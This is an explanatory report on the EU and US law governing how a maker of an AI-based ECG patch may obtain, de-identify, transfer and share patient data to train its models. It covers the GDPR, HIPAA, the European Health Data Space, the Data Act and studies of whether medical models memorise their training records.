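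Explicit consent is the clearest exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health data. Patients may consent to an area of research if nobody can yet specify the exact project, which helps hospitals that ask for consent on admission. If a patient withdraws consent, earlier training remains lawful, but the maker must stop using that patient's recording for new training.

The exception for health care covers a doctor or a contractor reading an ECG to treat the patient, but it is a poor fit for developing a commercial product. The public health exception mentions the quality and safety of medical devices, but both it and the research exception need a basis in EU or national law.

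It therefore matters whether the maker's work is scientific research. The GDPR's recitals include technological development and privately funded research in that term, so a profit motive does not rule it out. In earlier guidelines on consent, the EDPB described research as a project that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field. A study with a protocol, ethics committee approval and a plan to publish would fit this description better than routine tuning of a product already on sale.

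### Reusing data that a hospital collected for care

The Munich hospital recorded the ECGs to treat patients, so the GDPR forbids it to reuse them in ways incompatible with that purpose. Article 6(4) lists the factors for judging compatibility: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for patients and the safeguards. Treating patients is only loosely linked to developing a company's product, and the fact that the data concern health also weighs against reuse. But under Article 5(1)(b), reuse for scientific research is not considered incompatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply the safeguards in Article 89.

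Those safeguards mainly require researchers to use less data. They must use data that no longer identify anyone if this is enough for their purpose, and otherwise pseudonymise the data if they can. The hospital could remove names and insurance numbers, replace birth dates with ages, and shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. The intervals between heartbeats, which the software needs, would not change. The maker might still want sex, ethnic origin and other diagnoses to check that the data represent future patients. It can justify these fields and the number of recordings by documenting how the software performs without the fields or with fewer recordings.

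Article 89 also allows national law to restrict patients' rights of access, correction and objection where exercising them would seriously impair the research. Without such a law, the rights apply in full to any data that are still personal.

By the end of this process, the maker should have documented where the recordings came from, which legal ground and exception apply, how it weighed patients' interests, what it removed and when it will delete the rest. Training on health data at this scale will normally also require an impact assessment.

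### Where national health law changes the answer

Article 9(4) of the GDPR lets member states add conditions for processing health, genetic and biometric data. Because the research exception also depends on EU or national law, a project that is lawful without consent in one country can require it in another.

In Germany, section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act allows research with health data without consent if the research needs the data and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the patient's. The Health Data Use Act of 2024 also lets hospitals reuse their own treatment data for research, quality assurance and statistics, but they generally may not pass personal data to third parties under that act unless the patient agrees or another law permits it. State hospital laws and the criminal law on medical confidentiality add limits.

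Ireland's health research regulations of 2018 make explicit consent the standard safeguard, even if the researcher relies on a different legal ground. A researcher who cannot obtain consent may ask a national committee to decide that the public interest in the study significantly outweighs the need for it. In France, a research project must follow one of the standard methodologies issued by the data protection authority, the CNIL, or obtain the CNIL's authorisation.

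The German rules make it easier for the Munich hospital to train a model itself than to send its archive to the maker. The maker can therefore supply software that trains the model on the hospital's computers, so that only the finished model leaves. This avoids copying the recordings to the maker, but the maker still has to determine whether the model contains personal data.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

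A trained model stores numerical parameters rather than a list of patients, and some developers argue that it therefore cannot contain personal data. The EDPB rejected this as a general rule. Under its opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not

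The assessment covers all means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities decide case by case and start with the developer's documentation. They may consider how the developer limited the personal data it collected, made people harder to identify, prevented extraction and tested the model against current attacks. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

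If the developer trained the model unlawfully, the consequences depend on whether personal data remain in it and who uses it next. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

| Situation after unlawful training | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| Personal data remain, and the same controller uses the model | The authority decides case by case whether the original breach also makes the later use unlawful |
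| Personal data remain, and another controller uses the model | The authority considers whether the new controller properly checked how the developer had obtained the data |
| The developer has made the model anonymous before use | The original breach should not affect the model's operation; the GDPR still applies to new patients' data |

The Munich hospital would be in the second situation if it bought a patch whose model retained recordings that the maker had taken unlawfully. It should ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. Riskier uses require a more detailed check.

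In the third situation, a careless developer could obtain recordings unlawfully, train a model on them, prove that the model is anonymous and continue selling it. The authority can still act against the original training, but the patients whose data trained the model could not use the GDPR to stop its operation. Much therefore depends on how well anyone can test a model for traces of its training data.

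### Evidence on what models remember

Such tests have to distinguish memorised patient records from general medical knowledge. A model that predicts diabetes for a patient on insulin may simply have learned what insulin is for. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two in models trained on the records of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified American hospital records. The 49.5-million-parameter models take a patient's history as a sequence of coded events and predict the next one. The researchers ran three tests and compared patients in the training data with patients outside it.

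In the first test, the model received part of a patient's record and had to reconstruct the next 100 codes. The test covered 3,000 patients in each group. Longer excerpts improved the results for both groups. At later stages of training, with 320 to 400 codes of context, the model did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on the training patients.

The second test concerned depression, a sensitive diagnosis. The team chose 300 people with depression from each group and gave the model the shortest opening of each record that distinguished it from every other training record. The model then generated 20 continuations per person. At the model's best stage, depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so being in the training data made no measurable difference. The short openings may have made the test too easy to pass, because depression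 often appears much later in a record.

The third test was the most sensitive. The researchers added a random letter, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a separate model. Nothing in a medical history predicts the letter, so a model can beat chance only by memorising something about the individual. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others. The researchers also deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients. It scored 1.000 on them, which confirms that the test detects strong memorisation.

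The full-size model had therefore retained a little information about its patients as a group, but none of the attacks reliably exposed an individual. This supports the claim that models of that type are anonymous but does not prove it, because a stronger attack might succeed.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with the same hospital data. Given only a patient's age, the model never generated a given type of sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of its attempts. Given the first 50 codes of a record, it made 202 predictions above that threshold for mental health diagnoses and 162 for substance abuse. About 72% of its positive predictions for mental health and 58% for substance abuse were correct. Many of these cases could be sound inference rather than memorized data. In one, the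 model predicted HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit. The researchers call for special care with rare diagnoses and with patients over 85, who are easier to identify.

Models trained on free text can reveal far more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned language models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to diagnose disease. The models reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, and 98 of 200 manually reviewed outputs contained other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships. Memorisation increased with model size.

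The ECG patch's software returns a rhythm label rather than a patient's history, so its output gives an attacker less information. But none of these experiments tested such a classifier, so the maker would need to run its own tests. A feature that writes reports with a language model fine-tuned on doctors' letters would need much more scrutiny than the arrhythmia detector.

### Using sensitive data to detect bias

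A maker may also need sensitive data to find out whether its model works equally well for different groups. Age and sex are not special categories under the GDPR, but ethnic origin is, as are other illnesses such as diabetes. Article 4a of the AI Act permits the use of such data to detect and correct bias, to the extent strictly necessary. In the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, six conditions apply in addition to the GDPR:

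- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- (b) Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- (c) Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, under strict controls and with documentation.
- (d) No other party receives the data or has access to them.
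- (e) The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) Its records under Article 30 of the GDPR justify the use of sensitive data.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the former Article 10(5) offered this option only to providers of high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus extended it to deployers and providers of other AI systems and models, but they may use it only if the suspected bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Munich hospital could use this extension to check whether the patch misses more arrhythmias in patients of one ethnic origin. The maker probably has to rely on the extension too until August 2028, because no medical device is legally high-risk before then.

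According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the EDPB and EDPS had recommended limiting this use to cases where the risk of harm from bias is serious enough. The legislators partly adopted this idea in the list of harms but did not require a particular degree of severity.

Article 4a does not allow a company to train on sensitive data to improve performance in general. It also does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. Condition (d) could hinder a thorough check, because a maker could not simply send the data to an outside laboratory for bias testing. The laboratory might have to work with anonymised data or supply its test software for the maker to run.

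### The European Health Data Space as a later route

From March 2029, the maker will be able to apply for patient data through a public body instead of negotiating with each hospital. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which establishes the European Health Data Space, requires hospitals and other holders of health data to make that data available for certain purposes, including research that trains, tests and evaluates algorithms, expressly including those in medical devices and AI systems. The regulation forbids other uses, such as marketing or setting insurance premiums.

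The maker would apply to a health data access body, which each member state must set up, for a data permit. Its application would describe its purpose, the data it needs and its safeguards. The body normally has three months to decide and may take three more. If it grants the permit, it requests the hospitals' data, combines them and places them in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system where the maker's staff can work on them. The maker receives pseudonymised data only if it shows that anonymised data would not serve its purpose. It must not try to identify anyone. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once.

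The regulation requires the hospitals to supply the data, so they would not need patients' consent. The maker must still identify its own legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR if it wants pseudonymised data.

Patients can opt out of this secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that decision later. An opt-out does not remove data from projects that already have a permit. An opt-out system is likely to produce larger and more complete data sets than one based on consent, but it also includes people who never heard they had a choice.

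Users may take only non-personal data out of the secure environment, so the maker could export its trained model only if the model passed the EDPB's test for anonymity. An ECG classifier might pass, but a language model trained on doctors' letters could fail, which would leave the maker without a product to sell.

The regulation entered into force in March 2025 and generally applies from March 2027. Its rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029 for most data, including health records and data from medical devices, and from March 2031 for genetic data, clinical trial data and research cohorts. Until those dates, the maker depends on consent, national law and agreements with individual hospitals.

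### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would make training easier in several ways. Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's analysis for medical technology companies, describes these:

- Data would not be personal data for an organisation without the means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person.
- Research could count as scientific even if it served commercial interests.
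- Legitimate interests could be the ground for developing and operating AI.
- Developers could process health data that occurred incidentally in AI training, subject to safeguards.

None of this is law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the new definition of personal data and, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, chose to add standards for pseudonymisation. They accepted legitimate interests as a ground for AI training, although Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* had reported in April that they opposed this. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), people would keep a right to object, and Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Parliament plans to adopt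 its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that.

Supporters mainly argue that the changes would bring legal certainty and lower costs. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, notes that AI developers already rely on legitimate interests but that the legality of this was disputed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommends both AI provisions and criticises data protection enforcers for resisting any meaningful limit on what counts as personal data.

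In a joint opinion from February 2026, summarised in the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and EDPS opposed the new definition and saw no need for a special rule on legitimate interests, since that ground is already available. If legislators kept the rule, they wanted more transparency and clarity on the balancing test and the right to object. They also asked for a clearer scope for the exception on incidental data, but supported a harmonised definition of scientific research. Latvia objected, in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), that an exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

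The most disputed changes would matter less to the maker of the ECG patch than the debate suggests. A rule on legitimate interests would settle Article 6, but Article 9 is the harder problem for the maker. The Commission's exception for incidental data would suit a chatbot developer that finds a patient's story among billions of web pages, but not a company that deliberately collects 50,000 ECGs. A broader definition of research could help more, because it would weaken the objection that product development is too commercial to qualify. The research exception would still need a basis in EU or national law.

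## Obtaining American patient data and moving data across the Atlantic

The maker of the ECG patch also wants American training data. It asks the Ohio hospital, as it asked the hospital in Munich, for 50,000 archived ECGs, each with a cardiologist's diagnosis. Under HIPAA's Privacy Rule, the hospital may use or disclose protected health information only if the patient authorises it in writing or the rule permits it. Five routes could allow the hospital to share the ECGs.

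| Route | Must patients agree? | Main condition | Use for the 50,000 ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, payment and health care operations | No | The activity is normally the hospital's own | Covers a tool for the hospital itself, but not a product for sale |
| Authorisation | Yes, in writing | The form names the data, the recipients and the purpose | Requires up to 50,000 signatures |
| Research under a waiver | No | A review board finds minimal risk to privacy | Realistic for a joint study |
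| Limited data set | No | A data use agreement; research, public health or operations only | Realistic, and keeps exact dates |
| De-identified data | No | The hospital removes listed identifiers, or an expert finds very small risk | Realistic, and HIPAA sets no limits on later use |

### Hospital operations and patient authorisation

The hospital does not need patients' permission to use their records for treatment, payment or "health care operations". eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists the activities that count as operations. They include creating de-identified data, and quality improvement whose main purpose is not to obtain generalisable knowledge. The Ohio hospital could therefore train a model to catch arrhythmias that its own staff miss, and hire the maker as a business associate to do the work. Developing a product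 for other hospitals is not one of its operations. A business associate may combine data from several hospitals, but only for analyses related to those hospitals' operations, such as comparing how often each one misses atrial fibrillation.

A patient's authorisation can cover product development. Under the rules in eCFR, the form must describe the data, the recipients and each purpose in plain language, and give an end date unless the purpose is research. The hospital may not refuse ordinary treatment to someone who declines to sign. Patients can revoke an authorisation in writing, but this does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also accepts authorisations for future research if patients could reasonably expect the later use from the description. This route suits people who enrol in a trial of the patch, but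 it is impractical for an archive because the hospital would have to find thousands of former patients.

### Research under a waiver and limited data sets

HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge, and the definition does not exclude companies. An institutional review board, which is an ethics committee for research on people, or a privacy board can waive authorisation on three conditions:

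- The use poses no more than minimal risk to privacy. The researchers need a plan to protect identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible, and a written assurance that they will not reuse the data for other purposes.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- They could not practicably do it without protected health information.

The third condition is a problem for the maker if de-identified ECGs would be good enough. The maker would have a stronger case if it wanted to link each ECG to strokes that other hospitals treated later, because it would need identities to match the records. Before applying, the maker's staff may look through the archive to see whether the study is feasible, but they may not remove any protected health information from the hospital.

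A limited data set omits 16 kinds of direct identifiers, such as names, record numbers and device serial numbers, but may include exact dates, ages, towns and ZIP codes. It remains protected health information. The recipient must sign a data use agreement promising to safeguard the data, report misuse and not identify or contact anyone in the data set. A hospital that learns of a pattern of violations must take reasonable steps to end it and, if these fail, stop the disclosures and report the problem to HHS. HIPAA does not bind a company merely because it received data for research, so the agreement is the main check on the maker.

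### De-identifying one ECG record

eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets out two methods for the fifth route. Under the first, often called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifiers and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. Suppose one of the archived ECGs belongs to a 92-year-old woman who wore a monitor for two weeks in 2019.

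| Item in the record | After Safe Harbor | In a limited data set |
|---|---|---|
| Name, record number, monitor's serial number | Removed | Removed |
| Born 14 March 1927, aged 92 | "90 or older" | May stay |
| ZIP code 43215 | 432 | May stay |
| Recorded 3 to 17 June 2019 | 2019 | May stay |
| Sex and diagnosis | May stay | May stay |
| Comment: "former president of the state university" | Removed | May stay if the purpose requires it |
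| ECG trace | Probably stays | Probably stays |

The hospital can keep the first three digits of the ZIP code because more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them. It must delete the comment because it would know that the words identify one person, even though occupation is not on the list. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) uses almost the same example.

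It is less clear whether the ECG trace itself counts as an identifier. The list includes biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints, and researchers have shown that software can recognise people by their heartbeat, but the guidance does not mention ECGs. Under the guidance, linking a record to a person requires three things: distinctive data, another source that contains the person's name, and a way to connect the two. Few recipients have a second, named ECG of the same patient. A company that stores named recordings for many hospitals might have one, and if the hospital knows that the company can readily match the two recordings, it cannot use Safe Harbor.

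The second method, expert determination, can handle such a case. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is very small, even with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS does not require the expert to have a particular degree and sets no numerical limit for the risk. Its guidance cites estimates that the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, compared with more than half for full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code.

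For the ECG archive, an expert might let the hospital keep exact ages and the month of recording if it deleted ZIP codes altogether and the maker promised not to match traces. Exact ages would help the maker because atrial fibrillation is especially common in very old people, and Safe Harbor merges everyone over 89 into one group.

Under either method, the hospital may give each record a random code and keep the key, for example to add information about later strokes. It must not disclose the key.

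### What a vendor may do with hospitals' data, and what a hospital may sell

Once US hospitals use the patch, its maker holds identifiable recordings as their business associate. Removing identifiers is itself a use of protected health information, and according to HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information*, a business associate may do it only if its agreement with the hospital authorises it. The maker may then use the de-identified data for any purpose that other laws allow, including training a model for sale. One sentence in a service contract can therefore let the maker keep de-identified recordings permanently for training, and a hospital that wants to prevent this has to remove that sentence before signing.

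The maker will find it harder to justify training its own product on identifiable recordings, because the agreement generally allows only what the hospital itself may do. One exception, reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, lets a business associate use data for its own proper management and administration. The maker could argue that this includes fixing faults in its software, but the argument would be weaker for developing a new product for other customers.

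HIPAA also limits the sale of protected health information. A hospital that is paid for this information needs the patient's authorisation, which must disclose the payment. Indirect payment counts too, so a free software licence in return for records could be a sale. Bricker Graydon's *General Rules for Uses and Disclosures of Protected Health Information* lists exceptions, including one for otherwise permitted disclosures where the hospital receives only a reasonable fee for preparing and sending the data. These limits do not apply to de-identified data, so the hospital can charge the maker any price for them.

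### Why HIPAA does not follow the data into the model

Properly de-identified data are no longer protected health information. The Privacy Rule does not restrict their use, and the Security Rule does not require anyone to safeguard them, as HHS's *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified* confirms. The maker therefore needs no HIPAA risk analysis for its de-identified archive and no business associate agreement with the archive's cloud host. If a hacker copies the archive, HIPAA does not require the maker to notify anyone. Patients have no HIPAA right to learn that a model used their ECGs or to withdraw them, and HIPAA imposes no duties regarding the finished model.

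If a hospital or business associate later identifies a patient in the data, HIPAA protects that record again. A company outside HIPAA that buys the data and identifies someone does not violate HIPAA, though it may break its contract or a state law such as California's, which prohibits re-identifying such data in most circumstances.

A former patient challenged this kind of data sharing in *Dinerstein v. Google*. According to Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the University of Chicago gave Google the "de-identified" records of all adults treated at its hospital from January 2010 to June 2016. They wanted to build models to predict readmissions and other medical events. Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in June 2015, sued under state law because HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. The records still contained dates of treatment and doctors' notes, and Dinerstein argued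 that Google could combine them with location data from phones to identify patients. He also described the deal as a sale, since the university received a licence to use the resulting models.

The district court dismissed the case, and on 11 July 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. The Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Dinerstein v. Google*, reports that Dinerstein lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The complaint showed no actual harm, and the court considered the risk that Google would identify patients too speculative. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) called the ruling a major win for privacy compliance officers. But the appeals court did not decide whether the records met HIPAA's standard or whether the university had sold them. Patients who want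 a federal court to answer those questions must first show that the disclosure harmed them, and few would find out that someone had identified them.

### How often re-identification succeeds

How often attackers can identify people depends heavily on what the data contain and what else the attackers know. In a test for the US government around 2010, researchers tried to match about 15,000 hospital records that met the Safe Harbor standard with commercial data on named people. They correctly identified two patients, or 0.013%. In a later test, the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney correctly named 25% of the participants in a small environmental health study whose data also met the standard, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. Such studies record details of people's homes that hospital files usually lack.

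Doctors' notes are riskier than tables of ages and diagnoses. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of de-identification with language models, reports that older machine-learning tools find identifiers at rates in the mid- to high 90s in percent, but only in notes like those they were trained on. A tool that finds 97% of identifiers would leave 3,000 of every 100,000 in the text. Faulty redaction can also damage the medical content. For example, a tool that mistook the "Holter" in "Holter monitor" for a patient's name would delete the type of test.

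Even complete redaction may not prevent patients from being identified. Researchers in New York used a language model to match redacted notes to patients. The model correctly matched 9% of the notes after the best of three redaction tools had masked all the identifiers it was meant to find. The Ohio hospital's ECGs come with only an age group, a sex and a diagnosis, so they are more like the records in the government's test than like these notes. If the maker also asked for cardiologists' letters, the 0.013% figure would be a poor guide to its risk.

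### The case for and against the American rule

HHS defends de-identification mainly because it reduces privacy risks while letting researchers combine large data sets to compare treatments, assess policies and study disease. Safe Harbor is also simple enough that a small hospital can apply its list without hiring a statistician and know in advance whether it complies. HHS does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has the skills of a re-identification researcher, so knowing about published attacks is not by itself "actual knowledge" that patients are identifiable. The maker also benefits, because an archive that includes everyone is likely to represent future patients better than one limited to people who answered a letter.

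Critics can point out that HHS drew up most of the list more than twenty years ago, before smartphones recorded people's movements and language models could search notes. HHS accepts that the risk is "not zero", but patients bear it without being told and cannot opt out, while the hospital and the maker may profit.

The rule is easier to defend for the ECG records than for free text, where the evidence is worse. Its main weakness is that HIPAA does not stop an outside buyer from trying to identify patients. HHS allows hospitals to ban this by contract but does not require them to. A mandatory ban would place almost no burden on honest researchers, who already accept the same term for limited data sets.

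### The same file under the GDPR

Suppose the Ohio hospital removes the 18 identifiers, gives each ECG a random code and keeps the key. HIPAA then no longer restricts what the hospital or the maker does with the file. HIPAA's list of identifiers has no legal effect in the EU. The Munich hospital would still hold personal data under the GDPR if it prepared an identical file, and the maker might too, depending on the test in EDPS v SRB.

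Because the maker is an EU company, it must apply the European test to the Ohio file too. A file that the hospital could share freely in Ohio may therefore be regulated health data once the maker receives it. The maker would then need a legal ground and an exception for health data, even if the patients have never dealt with a European organisation.

Expert determination is closer to the GDPR's approach, because both depend on what people could realistically do with the data. However, the HIPAA expert assesses the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, while the GDPR test covers any means of identification that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Under the GDPR, an anonymous file can also become personal data later, when better matching software appears. HHS does not require experts to set an expiry date. Some do, but HHS takes the view that data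 a hospital has already released do not automatically lose their de-identified status on that date. The maker could ask one expert to assess the Ohio file under both laws and to repeat the assessment every few years.

### Lawful ways to send patient data to the United States

American law places few limits on exporting the Ohio recordings, and HIPAA does not restrict exports as such. A Justice Department rule in effect since April 2025 covers health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even if the hospital has de-identified the data. The rule is aimed mainly at China, Russia and some other countries, but a hospital that sells or licenses such an archive to a German company must get the company to promise not to pass it on to those countries.

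The GDPR is much stricter about data that leave the EU. If the maker wants its American subsidiary to train a model on the Munich ECGs, it first needs a legal ground and an exception for sharing them, as it would within Germany. It also needs one of three transfer routes:

- **An adequacy decision (Article 45).** The European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard. Its decision on the US covers only organisations that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.
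- **Appropriate safeguards (Article 46).** These are usually standard contractual clauses, a contract that the Commission has drafted, or binding rules within a group of companies. The exporter must check whether American surveillance law would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises, and add protection such as encryption if necessary.
- **Exceptions for specific situations (Article 49).** A patient can, for example, explicitly consent after a warning about the risks. Data protection authorities read these exceptions narrowly, so they are a poor basis for moving an archive.

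An American company joins the Data Privacy Framework by certifying to the US Department of Commerce that it follows its privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against participants that break their promises. The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Only organisations under the authority of the FTC or the Department of Transportation can join, which excludes many non-profit hospitals and universities. The maker's subsidiary could probably join. If the Ohio hospital is a non-profit, it would probably need standard contractual clauses to receive ECGs from Munich for a joint study.

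These rules still apply after names are removed, because the Commission's decision treats coded research data as personal data even if the American recipient does not have the key. If the maker trained the model in Munich and exported only the model, the transfer rules would not apply to the export, provided the model met the EU test for anonymity.

### The Data Privacy Framework in the courts

The Commission adopted the framework in 2023, and it is still valid in December 2026. The EU Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in 2020. This Safe Harbor is unrelated to the HIPAA method of the same name. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the Court found that US surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

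Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who also sits on the board of France's data protection authority, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Data Privacy Framework. He brought the case in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). His two main arguments were that the Data Protection Review Court, the US body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, is not independent, and that US intelligence agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed the action on 3 September 2025. Latombe appealed on 31 October, and the Court of Justice has yet to rule.

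A separate objection has since arisen because EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and on 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed the president to remove an FTC commissioner without cause (*Trump v. Slaughter*). In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the privacy group noyb counted 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC. noyb, whose founder Max Schrems brought the cases that ended the two earlier frameworks, called on the Commission to withdraw the decision. In July, the EDPB asked the Commission to review it.

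American and EU officials disagree with noyb. Duball reports that Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Commerce Department, sees no practical change in the FTC's role. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data, and does not affect the other transfer tools. Both officials help to run the framework they were defending. They may be right about how the FTC works today, but that does not answer the legal objection that the president can now dismiss the commissioners who enforce the rules. As of 19 November, Schrems was preparing a new challenge but had not filed it. The Commission's next evaluation is due in 2027, according to Euronews (2025).

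The maker can rely on the framework today and sign standard contractual clauses as a fallback. The clauses would help if the framework ended because of the FTC, but less if the Court of Justice found that Europeans have no independent remedy against US surveillance, because exporters using the clauses rely on the same remedy when they assess American law. The maker could avoid depending on the framework or the clauses by training on servers in Germany, as long as staff in the United States cannot open the recordings remotely, because remote access also counts as a transfer.

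## Sharing the data that a connected medical device produces

Once the ECG patch is on sale in Europe, both its maker and its customers have reasons to want its data. The maker could train its next model on the recordings. The Munich hospital might want to check the software's results, ask another company to read the recordings, or give them to researchers. Manufacturers have often decided who gets such data by controlling the servers, although this gave them no legal right to it. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) instead gives the user a right to the data.

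The Data Act has no general exemption for medical devices. The law firm Bird & Bird lists glucose monitors, smart insulin pens, pacemakers and MRI scanners as connected products. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026), which is not binding, confirms that the Act also applies to products that need a conformity assessment. An AI program sold without hardware is not itself a connected product, but it can be a "related service" if it affects how a device works.

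### Data the user can and cannot demand

The right covers data that the use of a product generates and that the data holder can obtain without disproportionate effort. The data may be raw or pre-processed to make them understandable and usable, for example by converting a sensor's signal into a temperature. The data holder must include the metadata needed to interpret them, such as time stamps. The Act excludes information that a company infers or derives from the data through additional investment, in particular with proprietary, complex algorithms.

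| Data from the ECG patch | Can the user demand them? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage readings from the electrodes | Yes | Raw data |
| ECG trace after noise filtering, with time stamps | Yes | Pre-processed data and metadata |
| Battery level, skin contact, fault messages | Yes | Data on the product's use and condition |
| Heart rate | Probably | A simple measurement, though the maker could argue that its software infers it |
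| "Atrial fibrillation" label and the software's confidence score | No, unless the contract includes them | Inferred by a proprietary algorithm |
| Trained model | No | Using the patch does not generate it |
| Readings that the patch neither stores nor transmits | No | Not readily available |

Excluding the label has a limited effect because the hospital receives it anyway as part of the service it pays for, and the patient can request it under the GDPR as personal data. Excluding the confidence score is a greater loss for the hospital, which can still count the software's errors but cannot tell whether those results had low confidence scores.

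The last row of the table gives makers a way to avoid sharing. A patch that analysed heartbeats on its own chip and sent only the label would produce no heartbeat trace for the hospital to request. The European Commission expects makers of products that can transmit data to consider feasible ways of providing the raw data too, such as temporary storage on the device. But a recital of the Act rules out a duty to store data centrally, and keeping fewer recordings protects patients' privacy.

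The Data Act still covers traces that have been pseudonymised or encrypted. The Commission also expects device makers to give users a reasonable chance to copy data before it is anonymised.

### Whether the hospital or the patient is the user

The Munich hospital is the user because it owns the patches. The European Commission compares people who merely benefit from a product with airline passengers, who have bought a journey but have no rights over the aircraft. A patient who wears the hospital's patch for two weeks is probably in the same position. A patient is a user if they buy or rent the patch themselves, or if they receive a related service for it, such as an app that changes the patch's settings. An app that only displays results would not make the patient a user.

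Patients who are not users still have rights under the GDPR. They can ask the hospital for a copy of their data, but can have it transferred to another organisation only if the hospital processes it on the basis of consent or a contract. A user's right under the Data Act applies whatever the legal basis and can include continuous, real-time access. Someone who buys the patch therefore has a stronger right to their heart trace than someone who receives the same patch from a hospital.

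It is less clear who must answer the hospital's request for ECG traces. The maker is probably not the data holder because it processes the traces for the hospital, but the Commission looks at who controls access to the data, which suggests that the maker is the holder. The hospital should be able to get the traces either way, since a processor must follow the controller's instructions, but the Data Act's rules on format, price and disputes might not apply. The hospital can avoid this problem by including those rules in its contract with the maker.

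### How a request works

Under Article 3, the seller must tell the hospital before the sale what type of data the patch can generate, in what format and roughly how much, where the patch stores the data and for how long, and how to retrieve them. If the patch took 250 readings a second, two weeks of use would produce about 302 million readings, or roughly 600 megabytes at two bytes each. A provider of a related service must also name the prospective data holder and state whether that holder expects to use the data itself, and why.

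If the hospital cannot download the data directly, it can request them electronically under Article 4. The maker may ask only for the information it needs to confirm that the hospital is the user. It must then supply the data:

- without undue delay, though the Act sets no number of days
- free of charge
- in the same quality as the maker has itself
- in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format
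- continuously and in real time, where this is relevant and technically feasible

An ECG file in an open format with time stamps would meet these requirements, but a scanned printout would not. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to make their data accessible. Manufacturers can choose between direct downloads and a request system, because direct access is required only "where relevant and technically feasible".

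Under Article 5, the hospital can have the maker send the data to a third party, such as a university or a competing analysis service. The hospital pays nothing, but the maker may charge the recipient reasonable compensation, including a profit margin, and must explain how it calculated the amount. Small and medium-sized companies and non-profit research organisations pay no more than the cost of making the data available, provided they do not belong to a larger group.

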